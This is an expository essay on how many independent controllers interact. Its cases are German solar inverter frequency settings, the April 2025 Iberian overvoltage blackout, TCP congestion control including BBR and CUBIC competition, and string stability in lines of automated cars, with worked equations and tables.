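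The response was in the right direction but far too large, like that of the five controllers. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from FNN, the German forum for network technology, describes two ways to make it gradual. An inverter could reduce its output along a curve as the frequency rose, which amounts to droop. Or installations could keep their on-off switches but have different thresholds, assigned at random by inverter type. If 9 GW of installations had thresholds spread evenly over half a hertz, for example, each rise of 0.01 Hz would disconnect only 180 MW. The group would then behave much like a single unit with droop, even though each installation would still only switch on or off.

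FNN counted about 315,000 existing installations that needed new settings, and exempted small rooftop systems on single-family homes. An ordinance of July 2012 allowed three years for the work. pv magazine (2014) reported that 200,000 installations had new settings by August 2014, after delays caused by the number of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers involved. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to stabilise the frequency in real events. The installations did not have to communicate with each other for the repair to work, but someone had to notice that a rule written for a few small generators now applied to several gigawatts.

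### How Spain controlled its voltage

On 28 April 2025 at 12:33, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that 55 million people were affected and more than 30 GW of power was lost. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, appointed an expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describe the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

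Voltage control is harder to share than frequency control because voltage differs from place to place, and only nearby equipment can control it well. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and injecting it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded transmission lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded ones produce it, so voltages tend to rise when power flows fall.

Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the local voltage. Bialek counts only ten that were doing so that day, mostly in the centre and north, while much of the wind and solar generation was in the southwest. The performance rules were loose. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that a station met its obligation if 9 of 12 samples in an hour were acceptable, and that the procedure did not explicitly specify how fast it had to respond. Several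 generators were on target in less than 75% of samples that morning. The panel did not determine whether they had broken the rules, since some may have had exemptions.

Wind and solar plants followed a different rule, called fixed power factor. Each absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to the active power it produced, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for every unit of active power. If it produces less active power, it also absorbs less reactive power, and the voltage rises.

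Operators could also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain they did this by hand, which took time.

### From oscillations to collapse

Two oscillations preceded the blackout. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Iberia swung at 0.63 Hz. The panel traced this oscillation to converters in southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to a malfunction in one solar plant's controls. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberia swung against the eastern end of the continental grid at about 0.2 Hz, a familiar pattern in Europe.

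Following their agreed procedure, Spanish and French operators reconnected lines, reduced exports to France and switched the direct-current link between the countries to a fixed power level. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that these measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. The voltage rose because reconnected lines produce reactive power and lower exports reduce the load on the lines. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

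| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. Small wind and solar units also reduce output or disconnect. |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada that carries 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing another 928 MW. |
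| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts. |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops. |

Albustami and Taha estimate that the first 500 MW reduction removed roughly 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption (MVAr is the reactive equivalent of a megawatt). The transformer near Granada was absorbing 165 MVAr when it disconnected. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection then disconnected them too.

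Albustami and Taha give a condition for one disconnection to cause another. If plant j was absorbing reactive power Q(j), its loss immediately triggers the protection at plant i when

S(i,j) × Q(j) / n(i) ≥ h(i)

S(i,j) is the rise in grid voltage at i per unit of absorption lost at j, and n(i) is the ratio of the transformer between the grid and the point where plant i measures its voltage. The margin h(i) is the gap between that measured voltage and the level at which the plant disconnects. Every disconnection reduces the margin at the remaining plants, so a plant that could withstand the first loss may disconnect after the second.

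The transformer also matters because a plant can disconnect while the grid voltage looks acceptable. Near Granada, the voltage on the grid side of the transformer was 417.9 kV at disconnection, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses.

Overvoltage protection disconnects plants to prevent excessive voltage from damaging their equipment. But these plants had been lowering the voltage, so disconnecting them raised it further for the rest. This is a more serious fault than Germany's. In Germany, solar installations disconnecting at 50.2 Hz would have pushed the frequency in the right direction but too hard, and different thresholds were enough to fix that. In Spain, different thresholds would have slowed the cascade, but every disconnection would still have raised the voltage.

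Other automatic responses had similar side effects. Load shedding disconnects customers when the frequency is too low, which is the correct response to a shortage of power. But it also reduces the flow on the lines and removes customers' reactive consumption. Bialek explains that this raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The fixed mode that had helped against the oscillations also kept the direct-current link exporting power to France until almost the end.

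The blackout was only partly a case of correct parts failing together. The panel found protection thresholds below the required levels, and some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Daily Sabah's *‘Overvoltage’ triggered major April blackout, Spain says* reports that Sara Aagesen, the Spanish minister responsible for energy, said companies had disconnected plants "inappropriately". But the rules required the fixed power factor, and load shedding worked as designed. Nobody can yet divide the blame precisely, because the reasons for many of the small disconnections remain unknown.

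### Inertia and renewables

In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal lost synchronism even with much more inertia, because the generators disconnected too quickly. Inertia slows changes in frequency, but the initial problem was voltage. Early public debate had centred on whether Spain had too much renewable energy and too little inertia. NREL, a US national laboratory, notes that Spain's reported inertia was 2.3 seconds, above the European minimum of 2, and that the share of renewables was similar to that of preceding days.

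The panel found a combination of causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections. Its final report calls this combination a "perfect storm", according to Maturana and Blackburn (2026). The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Renewables played a part in the blackout mainly because of the rule they followed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, points out that wind and solar plants can regulate voltage and that Spain had not required them to do it. The grid operator had already identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements. Portugal did require it, and no Portuguese generators disconnected until after 12:33:18. This suggests that the requirement may have helped, although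 the two grids differ in other ways, including where their generation is. As renewables replaced conventional plants, Spain lost voltage control that its rules did not require the new plants to provide. The growth of renewables exposed this weakness but did not make a blackout inevitable.

Spain also allowed the voltage on its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV. Plants could therefore disconnect at a voltage the operator considered acceptable. Even with reactors available, manual switching was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The panel found that only automatic voltage control by generators, direct-current links and similar fast equipment could have limited the rise in that time.

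### Changes after the blackout

The panel made 23 voluntary recommendations, 13 of them directly linked to the root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The panel recommends that generators respond to voltage wherever possible instead of using a fixed power factor, and that operators automate their reactors. Spain should keep its voltage within the European range of 380 to 420 kV, which would restore a margin below the disconnection thresholds. Plants should change their output more gradually, and small solar systems should stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. The panel also wants emergency plans to detect fast voltage changes, because load shedding reacts only to frequency. It calls for better damping and monitoring of oscillations across the continent.

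Network operators should also check the protection settings of individual plants. This would find wrong thresholds, but it would not show whether one disconnection leads to another, because that depends on the neighbouring plants and the state of the grid. Albustami and Taha propose a calculation that tests each possible event against the margins of all the plants together. In simulations of four standard test grids and a larger one with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time window they studied. But it needs the settings and voltages at each plant, which operators often lack. Where the data are insufficient, the method reports that it cannot guarantee safety.

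Spain's regulator, CNMC, opened proceedings against the grid operator and several power companies in April 2026. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that CNMC had calculated the first penalties, for minor infringements.

Since 17 March 2026, renewable plants that pass the grid operator's tests have been able to follow voltage-control instructions in real time. This adds a central signal to plants that previously followed only a fixed local rule. Acosta (2026) reported in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that the operator had authorised 15 GW out of a possible 32.5 GW by the end of October. Meanwhile, the operator has scheduled more gas-fired plants to help control the voltage, which consumers ultimately pay for, though it needs fewer as more renewable plants join.

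## How computers on the internet avoid congestion

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, called this the first of a series of "congestion collapses". The equipment was still working, but much of the network's capacity was taken up by second and third copies of data that would have arrived anyway.

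### Why resending made it worse

Computers on the internet send data in packets, which routers pass from link to link. When packets arrive faster than the next link can carry them, the router holds them in a buffer and discards any that do not fit. The sending and receiving computers run the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). Under TCP, the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender resends any packet not acknowledged within a time limit.

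Senders resent packets too soon when the network was busy. The standard advice was to keep a running average of the round-trip time, from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, and to resend the packet if no acknowledgement arrived within twice that time. Jacobson calculated that this works up to a load of about 30% of capacity. On a busier network, queues make the round-trip time longer and far more variable. At 75% load, it can vary by a factor of 16. Many packets were therefore still waiting in a queue when their time limits expired. Senders then added second copies to the queues, and the longer queues made more time limits expire.

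Sending too much does not by itself cause a collapse. In a later test, four senders without congestion control sent 25% more than their shared link could carry. Jacobson pointed out that if they had re-sent only the discarded packets, the link would still have delivered data at its full rate, and their behaviour would have been "anti-social but not self-destructive". But they also re-sent packets that were merely late, which wasted a quarter of the link's capacity. Like the Spanish power plants that disconnected to protect themselves, each sender responded in a way that was sensible for itself but worsened the conditions that had triggered the response. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) blamed much of the problem on how programmers had implemented the protocols rather than on the protocols themselves.

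### Add a little, halve on loss

Jacobson and Mike Karels improved the timer so that it also tracked how much the round-trip time varied, and made senders wait exponentially longer after each failed attempt. They also gave each sender a congestion window, a limit on the number of packets it may have in transit without an acknowledgement. The sending rate is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time. The window changes as follows:

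1. A new connection starts with a window of one packet and adds one for every acknowledgement, which doubles the window each round trip.
2. When a packet is lost, the sender records half the current window as a threshold, goes back to one packet and repeats the fast growth up to the threshold.
3. Above the threshold, the sender adds only one packet per round trip until the next loss.

Later versions usually skip the restart and continue from the halved window. Engineers call the rule additive increase, multiplicative decrease.

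Computers treat lost packets as a sign of congestion because damage in transit is rare, so a loss probably means that a buffer somewhere is full. Routers already discard packets when they run out of space, so the scheme needed no new equipment. But packet loss carries much less information than grid frequency. A sender detects only the losses on its own route and has no information about how many others share the link or whether its own share is fair.

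The decrease is multiplicative because queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and senders have to slow down at least as quickly. Jacobson rejected a multiplicative increase because it would overshoot the link's capacity, and the resulting queue takes much longer to clear than the link takes to fill.

The table shows his test with four senders on a link that could carry 25 kilobytes of data per second.

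| | Without congestion avoidance | With congestion avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Of which resent | 4,000 | 89 |
| Data rates of the four connections (KB/s) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |

The remaining inequality came from two receivers whose older software delayed acknowledgements, so their senders transmitted in bursts and lost more packets.

### Why two senders approach equal shares

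*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explains why the rule tends to equalise the senders' rates. Suppose two senders transmit at rates of 80 and 10 over a link with a capacity of 100. Each adds 1 per step, and both halve their rates when the total reaches 100. Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap of 70 unchanged, but halving them also halves the gap.

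| Loss | Rates just before | Rates just after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85 and 15 | 42.5 and 7.5 | 35 |
| 2nd | 67.5 and 32.5 | 33.8 and 16.3 | 17.5 |
| 3rd | 58.8 and 41.3 | 29.4 and 20.6 | 8.8 |
| 4th | 54.4 and 45.6 | 27.2 and 22.8 | 4.4 |
| 5th | 52.2 and 47.8 | 26.1 and 23.9 | 2.2 |

The other simple combinations do not have this effect. If senders add a fixed amount to speed up and subtract a fixed amount to slow down, the gap between their rates stays at 70. If they multiply in both directions, the first sender's rate stays eight times the second's. If they multiply to speed up and subtract to slow down, the gap widens until the slower sender's rate reaches zero.

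The argument assumes that both senders detect every overload and react at the same moment. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call this assumption unrealistic. If only the slower sender loses a packet at the first overload, the rates become 85 and 7.5, and the gap widens to 77.5. The faster sender usually loses more packets because it has more of them in the queue, so the rates tend to become equal but are not guaranteed to.

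### The optimisation problem behind the rule

A decade after Jacobson's paper, mathematicians found that senders of this general kind jointly solve a problem that none of them has any representation of. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, and Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, give each sender s a utility function U(s), which measures the benefit of sending at rate x(s) and rises more and more slowly as the rate increases. In Low and Lapsley's form, the problem is to

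maximise U(1) + U(2) + … + U(n)

while keeping the total rate on every link within that link's capacity.

Solving this centrally would require every utility function and every route. Low and Lapsley instead give each link a price, which the link adjusts using only its own load:

new price = old price + γ × (load − capacity), but never less than zero

Each sender receives q, the sum of the prices along its route, and chooses the rate that maximises U(s) − q × x(s). At that rate, the extra benefit per unit of additional rate equals q. If the prices are right, the rates the senders choose individually also solve the problem for the whole network.

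Suppose links A and B each have a capacity of 90. Sender 1 uses both links, sender 2 uses only A, and sender 3 uses only B. If each sender has the utility log x, its best rate is 1/q, where q is the sum of the prices on the links it uses. The price of each link settles at 1/60, so senders 2 and 3 transmit at 60. Sender 1 faces a combined price of 1/30 and transmits at 30, which leaves both links exactly full. Equal shares would have given each sender 45, for a total of 135 instead of 150.

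Low and Lapsley proved that their prices lead to the optimal rates if the step size γ is small enough, even when senders and links use somewhat outdated information. γ must be smaller when more senders share the busiest link, which is the same dependence on n as in the worked example with identical controllers. Kelly and colleagues proved that their algorithms are stable by showing that the network's overall objective keeps improving until the rates reach the optimum, although no part of the network calculates this objective.

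No money changes hands, and unlike the market for smart matter, this one needs no auction. The price can be the probability that a link drops a packet, or marks it with a warning bit. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, used this interpretation to work out what Jacobson's rule maximises. If T is the round-trip time and p is the small probability of loss along the route, the rate settles at about

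x = (1/T) × √(2/p)

which is the best choice for a sender with the utility −2/(T²x).

Probably nobody would choose this utility on purpose. It gives a sender with a round trip of 20 milliseconds ten times the rate of one with a round trip of 200 milliseconds on the same congested link. Kelly shows that this bias towards short round trips can also distort where companies place their equipment. A store of popular files can deliver data faster from a location that users reach over two short, congested links than from one they reach over a single congested link and a long, empty one, even though the first location uses twice as much of the scarce capacity. The theory shows that the senders optimise something together, but whether the result is desirable depends on the rule they follow.

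### How delay limits the gain

A sender learns about congestion only after a round trip. The simplest model of a delayed correction is

x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

Here x is the deviation of the sending rate from its equilibrium, x′ is its rate of change, k is the gain and T is the delay. The loop is stable, meaning the deviation dies out, only if kT is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Any positive gain would make it stable if there were no delay.

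Substituting a steady oscillation, x = sin(ωt), into the equation shows where the limit comes from. The left side becomes ω cos(ωt), and the right side becomes −k sin(ωt − ωT). They are equal when ωT = π/2 and ω = k, so kT = π/2. At this limit, the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, and the oscillation has a period of 4T and stays the same size. With a higher gain, the oscillation grows. When kT is below about 0.37, the deviation dies out without overshooting.

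A sender with a round trip of 10 milliseconds can therefore use a gain of up to 157 per second, but one with a round trip of 200 milliseconds must stay below 7.9 per second. Congestion windows help keep senders within these limits. Acknowledgements arrive one round trip after the packets they confirm, so a sender that changes its window by a given amount per round trip automatically reacts more slowly over a longer route.

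Kelly describes a similar condition for whole networks, which Glenn Vinnicombe proved. Suppose a 1% increase in load raises a link's signal by at most β%, and each acknowledgement adds a × wⁿ packets to a window of w packets. The equilibrium is then stable against small disturbances if, for every sender,

a × wⁿ < π/(2β)

Each sender can satisfy this without any information about the others. *End-to-end congestion control for the Internet* (2001) likewise aims for conditions in which each computer needs to know only its own round-trip delay. But whoever designs the rule must know β, so the senders' independence at run time again depends on what the designer knew.

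For Jacobson's rule, a is 1 and n is −1, so the condition requires a window of more than 2β/π packets. Connections with large windows are far above this minimum and adapt more slowly than they need to. This conclusion assumes that the link signals congestion gradually. If a link drops nothing until it is full and then drops exactly the excess, a corrected version of Kelly's analysis guarantees stability only for windows below about three packets. Larger windows may still be stable, but the abrupt signal adds gain that the senders do not control.

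Most of this theory came after the rule was in use. Paganini and colleagues note that computer scientists designed congestion control largely without feedback theory, which was of little use for a system both so decentralised and so strongly coupled.

### Backing off in step

The two-sender argument relies on both senders halving their rates at the same time, but simultaneous halving wastes capacity. When ten equal senders fill a link, the load drops by 50% if all of them halve their rates, but by only 5% if one does. Router buffers can keep the link busy during the dip, but they lengthen queues and delays.

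A router that drops packets only when its buffer is full tends to drop them from many senders at once. Random early detection avoids this by dropping or marking a few randomly chosen packets while the queue is still growing, so different senders slow down at different times. Low and Lapsley developed a variant of it to communicate their prices to senders. Random shutoff thresholds would similarly have kept German solar inverters from all disconnecting at once.

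### CUBIC and BBR on the same link

Jacobson's original rule is no longer the most common. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) reports that CUBIC is the dominant algorithm and that Google uses the third version of BBR for google.com and YouTube. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that BBR accounts for about 40% of internet traffic by volume.

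CUBIC still relies on packet loss to detect congestion. It cuts its window by 30% after a loss, then increases it along a cubic curve that flattens near the size at which the loss occurred and steepens beyond it. If the loss occurred at a window of 100 packets, the window takes about 4.2 seconds to return to that size, regardless of the round-trip time.

BBR estimates the capacity available to it and the round-trip time without queues. Multiplying the two gives the bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data that fills the route without any queue. BBR keeps at most about twice this amount in transit. The first version of BBR regularly raises its rate by a quarter to look for more capacity. If it has not measured a lower round-trip time for ten seconds, it almost stops sending for 200 milliseconds so that the queue can empty and it can measure again. It does not slow down in response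 to packet loss.

*A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) explains why BBR and CUBIC often oscillate when they share a link. CUBIC keeps sending while BBR pauses, so the queue may not empty. BBR's estimate of the route's delay then includes time spent in the queue, and in one experiment the estimate was 34% too high. For the next ten seconds BBR keeps too much data in transit, which causes losses and makes CUBIC shrink its window. At the next pause the queue empties, BBR corrects its estimate and slows down, and CUBIC grows until the cycle repeats. Several BBR connections synchronise their pauses, so the oscillation can persist in larger groups.

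In their tests with ten connections on a 100 Mbit/s link, BBR took more than its proportional share, especially when BBR connections were in the minority. An earlier model by Ware and colleagues explains part of this. It predicts the share of a link that the loss-based connections get between them as

1/2 − 1/(2X) − 4N/q

where X is the buffer size in multiples of the bandwidth-delay product, q is the same size in packets and N is the number of BBR connections. The number of loss-based connections does not appear. With X = 4 and q = 500, a single BBR connection gets about 62% of the link, whether it competes with one CUBIC connection or nine. Nine would have to share the remaining 38%, or about 4% each. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that the model agreed well with their measurements of the first version of BBR against a single loss-based connection, but that the third version departed clearly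 from existing models.

The newer versions of BBR still have the problem, but in a different form. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) compares all three versions with CUBIC under the same Wi-Fi conditions.

| Version of BBR | Result when competing with CUBIC |
|---|---|
| First | BBR often exceeds 7.5 Mbit/s, while CUBIC stays below 5 |
| Second | BBR often gives way, sometimes falling below 2 Mbit/s |
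| Third | One rises towards 7.5 Mbit/s as the other falls to 2 or 3, then they swap |

Scherrer and colleagues also found that the second and third versions, along with several modifications of their own, reduce the oscillation but have drawbacks in fairness or responsiveness.

Congestion-control algorithms can share a link fairly with copies of themselves but unfairly with other algorithms. In the tests in *TCP ROCCET* (2025), two CUBIC connections shared a link almost equally, and so did two connections using the third version of BBR. ROCCET, a more cautious variant of CUBIC that reacts to rising round-trip times, always got less than 30% of a 50 Mbit/s link when competing with BBR, and with larger buffers it did even worse against CUBIC. A developer who tests a new algorithm only against copies of itself would miss these effects, and one who writes a cautious algorithm has reason to expect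 it to perform poorly in a mixed network.

### Compliance is voluntary

Congestion control runs on the sender's own computer, and an ordinary router does not check whether the sender follows any particular rule. Kelly notes that keeping the network simple made new applications easy to introduce but left much of the responsibility for cooperation to the computers at its edges.

If one sender transmits at a constant rate of 60 on a link with a capacity of 100 and ignores all losses, two senders that follow Jacobson's rule will share the remaining 40. If the first sender raises its rate to 95, the other two will share 5. Senders that slow down in response to losses lose capacity to those that don't, and if enough senders stop responding, congestion collapse becomes possible again. Any shared queue has this weakness, including a job queue that AI agents can flood with requests.

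A sender can also take more than its share while following the rule exactly, by opening several connections. Connections with equal round-trip times get about equal shares of a link, so a computer that splits a transfer across ten connections gets about 91% of a link it shares with one competing connection. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* tests this kind of splitting as an ordinary way to move large files.

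Jacobson recognised in 1988 that the sending computers could prevent overload but could not ensure fair shares, because only the routers where traffic meets have the information to do that. He proposed that routers should drop more packets from senders that exceed their share. Some current routers achieve a similar result with FQ-CoDel, which puts connections into separate queues, serves the queues in turn and drops packets from those with persistent delays. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, tested FQ-CoDel on a commercial Wi-Fi router and found that it made the third version of BBR much fairer when competing with CUBIC. FQ-CoDel protects a connection only if the congested router uses it, and a computer that opens ten connections still gets up to ten turns in each round.

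## Lines of automated vehicles and the growth of small errors

In a line of automated cars, each controller disturbs only the car behind it, whereas internet senders affect each other through a shared queue. Each car accelerates or brakes to keep a target gap to the car ahead. This control loop can be stable on its own, but the car's corrections disturb the next car, which may respond with slightly larger ones, so a small error can grow from car to car.

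### String stability

Let e(i) be the spacing error of car i, the difference between its actual and its desired gap. If the error of one car oscillates steadily at frequency ω, the error of the next car oscillates at the same frequency with a different amplitude:

amplitude of e(i) = |T(ω)| × amplitude of e(i−1)

The factor |T(ω)| is the gain from one car to the next. A line is string stable if this gain does not exceed 1 at any frequency.

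With a peak gain of 1.1, an error of 1 metre becomes 1.1 metres at the next car, a change hardly anyone would notice. After 20 cars it becomes 1.1²⁰ metres, or about 6.7 metres. With a gain of 0.9, it would shrink to 12 centimetres after the same number of cars.

### Why a fixed distance fails

The simplest rule for a close formation is to stay a fixed distance, say 5 metres, behind the car ahead. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that no linear controller can make this rule string stable if it measures only the gap to the car ahead. Earlier researchers had shown this for particular controllers.

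Suppose the car ahead speeds up from 20 to 22 metres per second. The follower reacts a little late, so the gap grows. To get back to the fixed distance, the follower has to drive faster than 22 metres per second for a while. The car behind it also falls behind and has to catch up, and the overshoots tend to accumulate down the line.

The proof works with frequencies. A car's engine and brakes change its acceleration, which adds up to speed, which adds up to position. Because of these two stages, the gain is exactly 1 for extremely slow oscillations. For any stable controller it must also satisfy

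∫ ln|T(ω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards

The logarithm is negative wherever the gain is below 1, which is always the case at high frequencies because a heavy car cannot follow fast oscillations. The integral can reach zero or more only if the logarithm is positive at some other frequency, where the gain must exceed 1. Tuning the controller can move this amplification to other frequencies but cannot remove it.

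In Seiler and colleagues' example, the peak gain is 1.21, for oscillations with a period of about 7 seconds. A line of 20 cars would amplify such an error by a factor of about 45. The theorem shows that the peak must exceed 1, but not by how much, so short lines may be tolerable. With a peak of 1.01, an error grows by only 22% over 20 cars, though it nearly triples over 100. The analysis also assumes that all cars are identical and ignores complications such as wind drag. Seiler and colleagues acknowledge that real cars never quite fit these assumptions.

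### Two remedies

One remedy is to make the gap grow with speed. Drivers learn this as the two-second rule, and engineers call the number of seconds the time gap. In the example above, a time gap of 1.5 seconds means that the follower should be 3 metres further back at 22 metres per second than at 20. It can keep some of the extra distance that opened because it reacted late, so it no longer has to overshoot. Klinge and Middleton derived a formula for the smallest time gap that guarantees string stability. The remedy takes up road space, and some formations cannot use it. Aircraft that fly in formation to save fuel, for instance, depend on precise sideways spacing.

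The other remedy is to broadcast the leader's position to every car. Seiler and colleagues split each controller's effort equally between correcting the gap to the car ahead and correcting the car's position relative to the leader. Only the gap correction passes errors on, so the gain halves at every frequency and its peak falls from 1.21 to 0.605. Errors then shrink along the line, even when the cars keep a fixed distance. Cars that followed only the leader's signal would pass on no errors, but they wouldn't react if the car ahead slowed unexpectedly, so the split is a compromise.

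The broadcast is a shared signal, like grid frequency, but it needs a radio link to every car. If the link fails, the cars can measure only the gap ahead, and the theorem applies again.

A third idea avoids radio by having each car also measure the gap behind it. Seiler and colleagues showed that this fails too when a car gives both gaps equal weight and its controller does not accumulate past errors. The largest effect that disturbances can have on the spacing errors then grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cars.

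### Lines that move like an accordion

A line can be string stable and still fail to keep its shape. Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011), in *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, studied long formations in which small random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, push on every vehicle. Together, these disturbances make the whole formation slowly stretch and contract, even though none of them grows as it travels down the line and the distances between neighbours look well controlled.

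If a line of 100 cars becomes 50 metres too long, each gap is only about half a metre too wide, so each controller measures a small error and makes a small correction. The springs in the chain of pendulums likewise resisted the single arch only weakly.

Bamieh and colleagues calculated how far a vehicle typically strays from its proper place relative to the formation's average. This distance depends on what the vehicles can measure.

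| Measurements available to each vehicle | Growth of the variance with N vehicles | Typical deviation with 100 vehicles compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only position and speed relative to its neighbours | N³ | About 32 times larger |
| Also its own error in either position or speed, measured against a plan for the whole formation | N | About 3 times larger |
| Also its own errors in both | None | The same |

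For a broad class of linear rules that use only nearby vehicles, the paper proved that no tuning can keep the variance from growing at these rates if the engines and brakes have limited force. Raising the gains as the line gets longer would reduce the deviations, but it would eventually demand more force than any real vehicle can produce. The shape of the formation matters more than the tuning, because if vehicles can also measure their own speed error, local control can hold a three-dimensional lattice in shape at any size, but it cannot do this for a line.

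According to the paper, the accordion motion is not a safety problem, because neighbouring vehicles keep their distance, but it may reduce the number of vehicles a road can carry. A line of vehicles can prevent it only if each vehicle has some information about the whole line, such as a schedule or the leader's position.

### Commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows down to keep a time gap behind a slower car. It already uses the first remedy, which works only if the time gap is long enough. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles.

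In most tests, one car followed another that changed speed according to a script. The manufacturers' software is secret, so the researchers fitted a simple model to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

Here h is the time gap, and k₁ and k₂ are gains. The full model also includes a delay in measuring the car ahead. Without the delay, a line of such cars is string stable only if

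k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

Under the fixed-distance rule, h = 0, so the left side is zero and no gains are high enough to meet the condition. For the fitted values, the left side ranges from 0.30 to 0.89, so all seven cars fail by a wide margin at both their shortest and longest settings. The delay makes the condition harder to meet. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in their analysis and also found every car to be string unstable at both settings.

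They then tested a line of real cars. Seven identical cars, with their cruise control set to the shortest following distance, followed a lead car that slowed from 50 miles per hour to 44. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last one dropped below 25 miles per hour, the minimum for its cruise control, which handed control back to the driver. The dip in speed had grown from 6 miles per hour to more than 25, increasing by an average factor of about 1.23 per car.

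With the same gains and no delay, this model would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds, instead of 0.8, to be string stable. At 50 miles per hour, and assuming cars 5 metres long, the longer gap would reduce a lane's capacity from about 2,600 cars per hour to about 1,200. Higher gains would allow a shorter gap, but only if the delay is short. No choice of gains makes the fitted model string stable when the time gap is shorter than the delay.

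Testing a single car cannot reveal this fault, and an ordinary two-car test will probably miss it too, because the follower overshoots only a little, keeps a safe distance and settles down. Gunter and colleagues detected the instability from two-car tests, but only because they looked for amplification and used a model to work out its effect on a longer line. The model still underestimated how much the last of the seven cars would slow, predicting that its speed would fall to just under 34 miles per hour. A two-car test that measured only the gain would also miss the accordion motion, which can occur even when the gain never exceeds 1.

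*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews several other road tests that found string instability, and reports evidence that long time gaps can make commercial systems string stable. In Gunter and colleagues' simulations, longer gaps slowed the growth of errors in most models but did not stop it, so whether a long gap is enough probably depends on the car. Gunter and colleagues studied cars from 2018, so their results may not apply to current ones. They also did not compare the systems with human drivers, who may amplify disturbances even more.

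### One controlled car on a ring road

Human drivers amplify small errors. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues had people drive around a circular track, and stop-and-go waves appeared without any obstacle or lane change. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring and controlled the speed of one car. They told the other drivers to close any gap that opened up.

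The controlled car was designed to drive at the average speed of the traffic. When the car ahead accelerated, the controlled car let a gap open, and when the car ahead braked, it used up the gap instead of braking. This gave the cars behind a steady car to follow. The researchers tried three versions of this control method, and the table compares the first period with waves to the best period under control.

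| Control of the one car | Variation in speed (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, target speed set by an observer | −81% | −43% | +14% |
| Trained driver, target speed set by an observer | −50% | −22% | +10% |
| Computer, target speed from the car's own average | −55% | −28% | −3% |

In the first version, hard braking fell from 8.6 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.1. But the result depended on the target speed. At 7.5 metres per second, the controlled car matched the traffic almost exactly. When the observer raised the target to 8, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and had to brake, and the wave returned.

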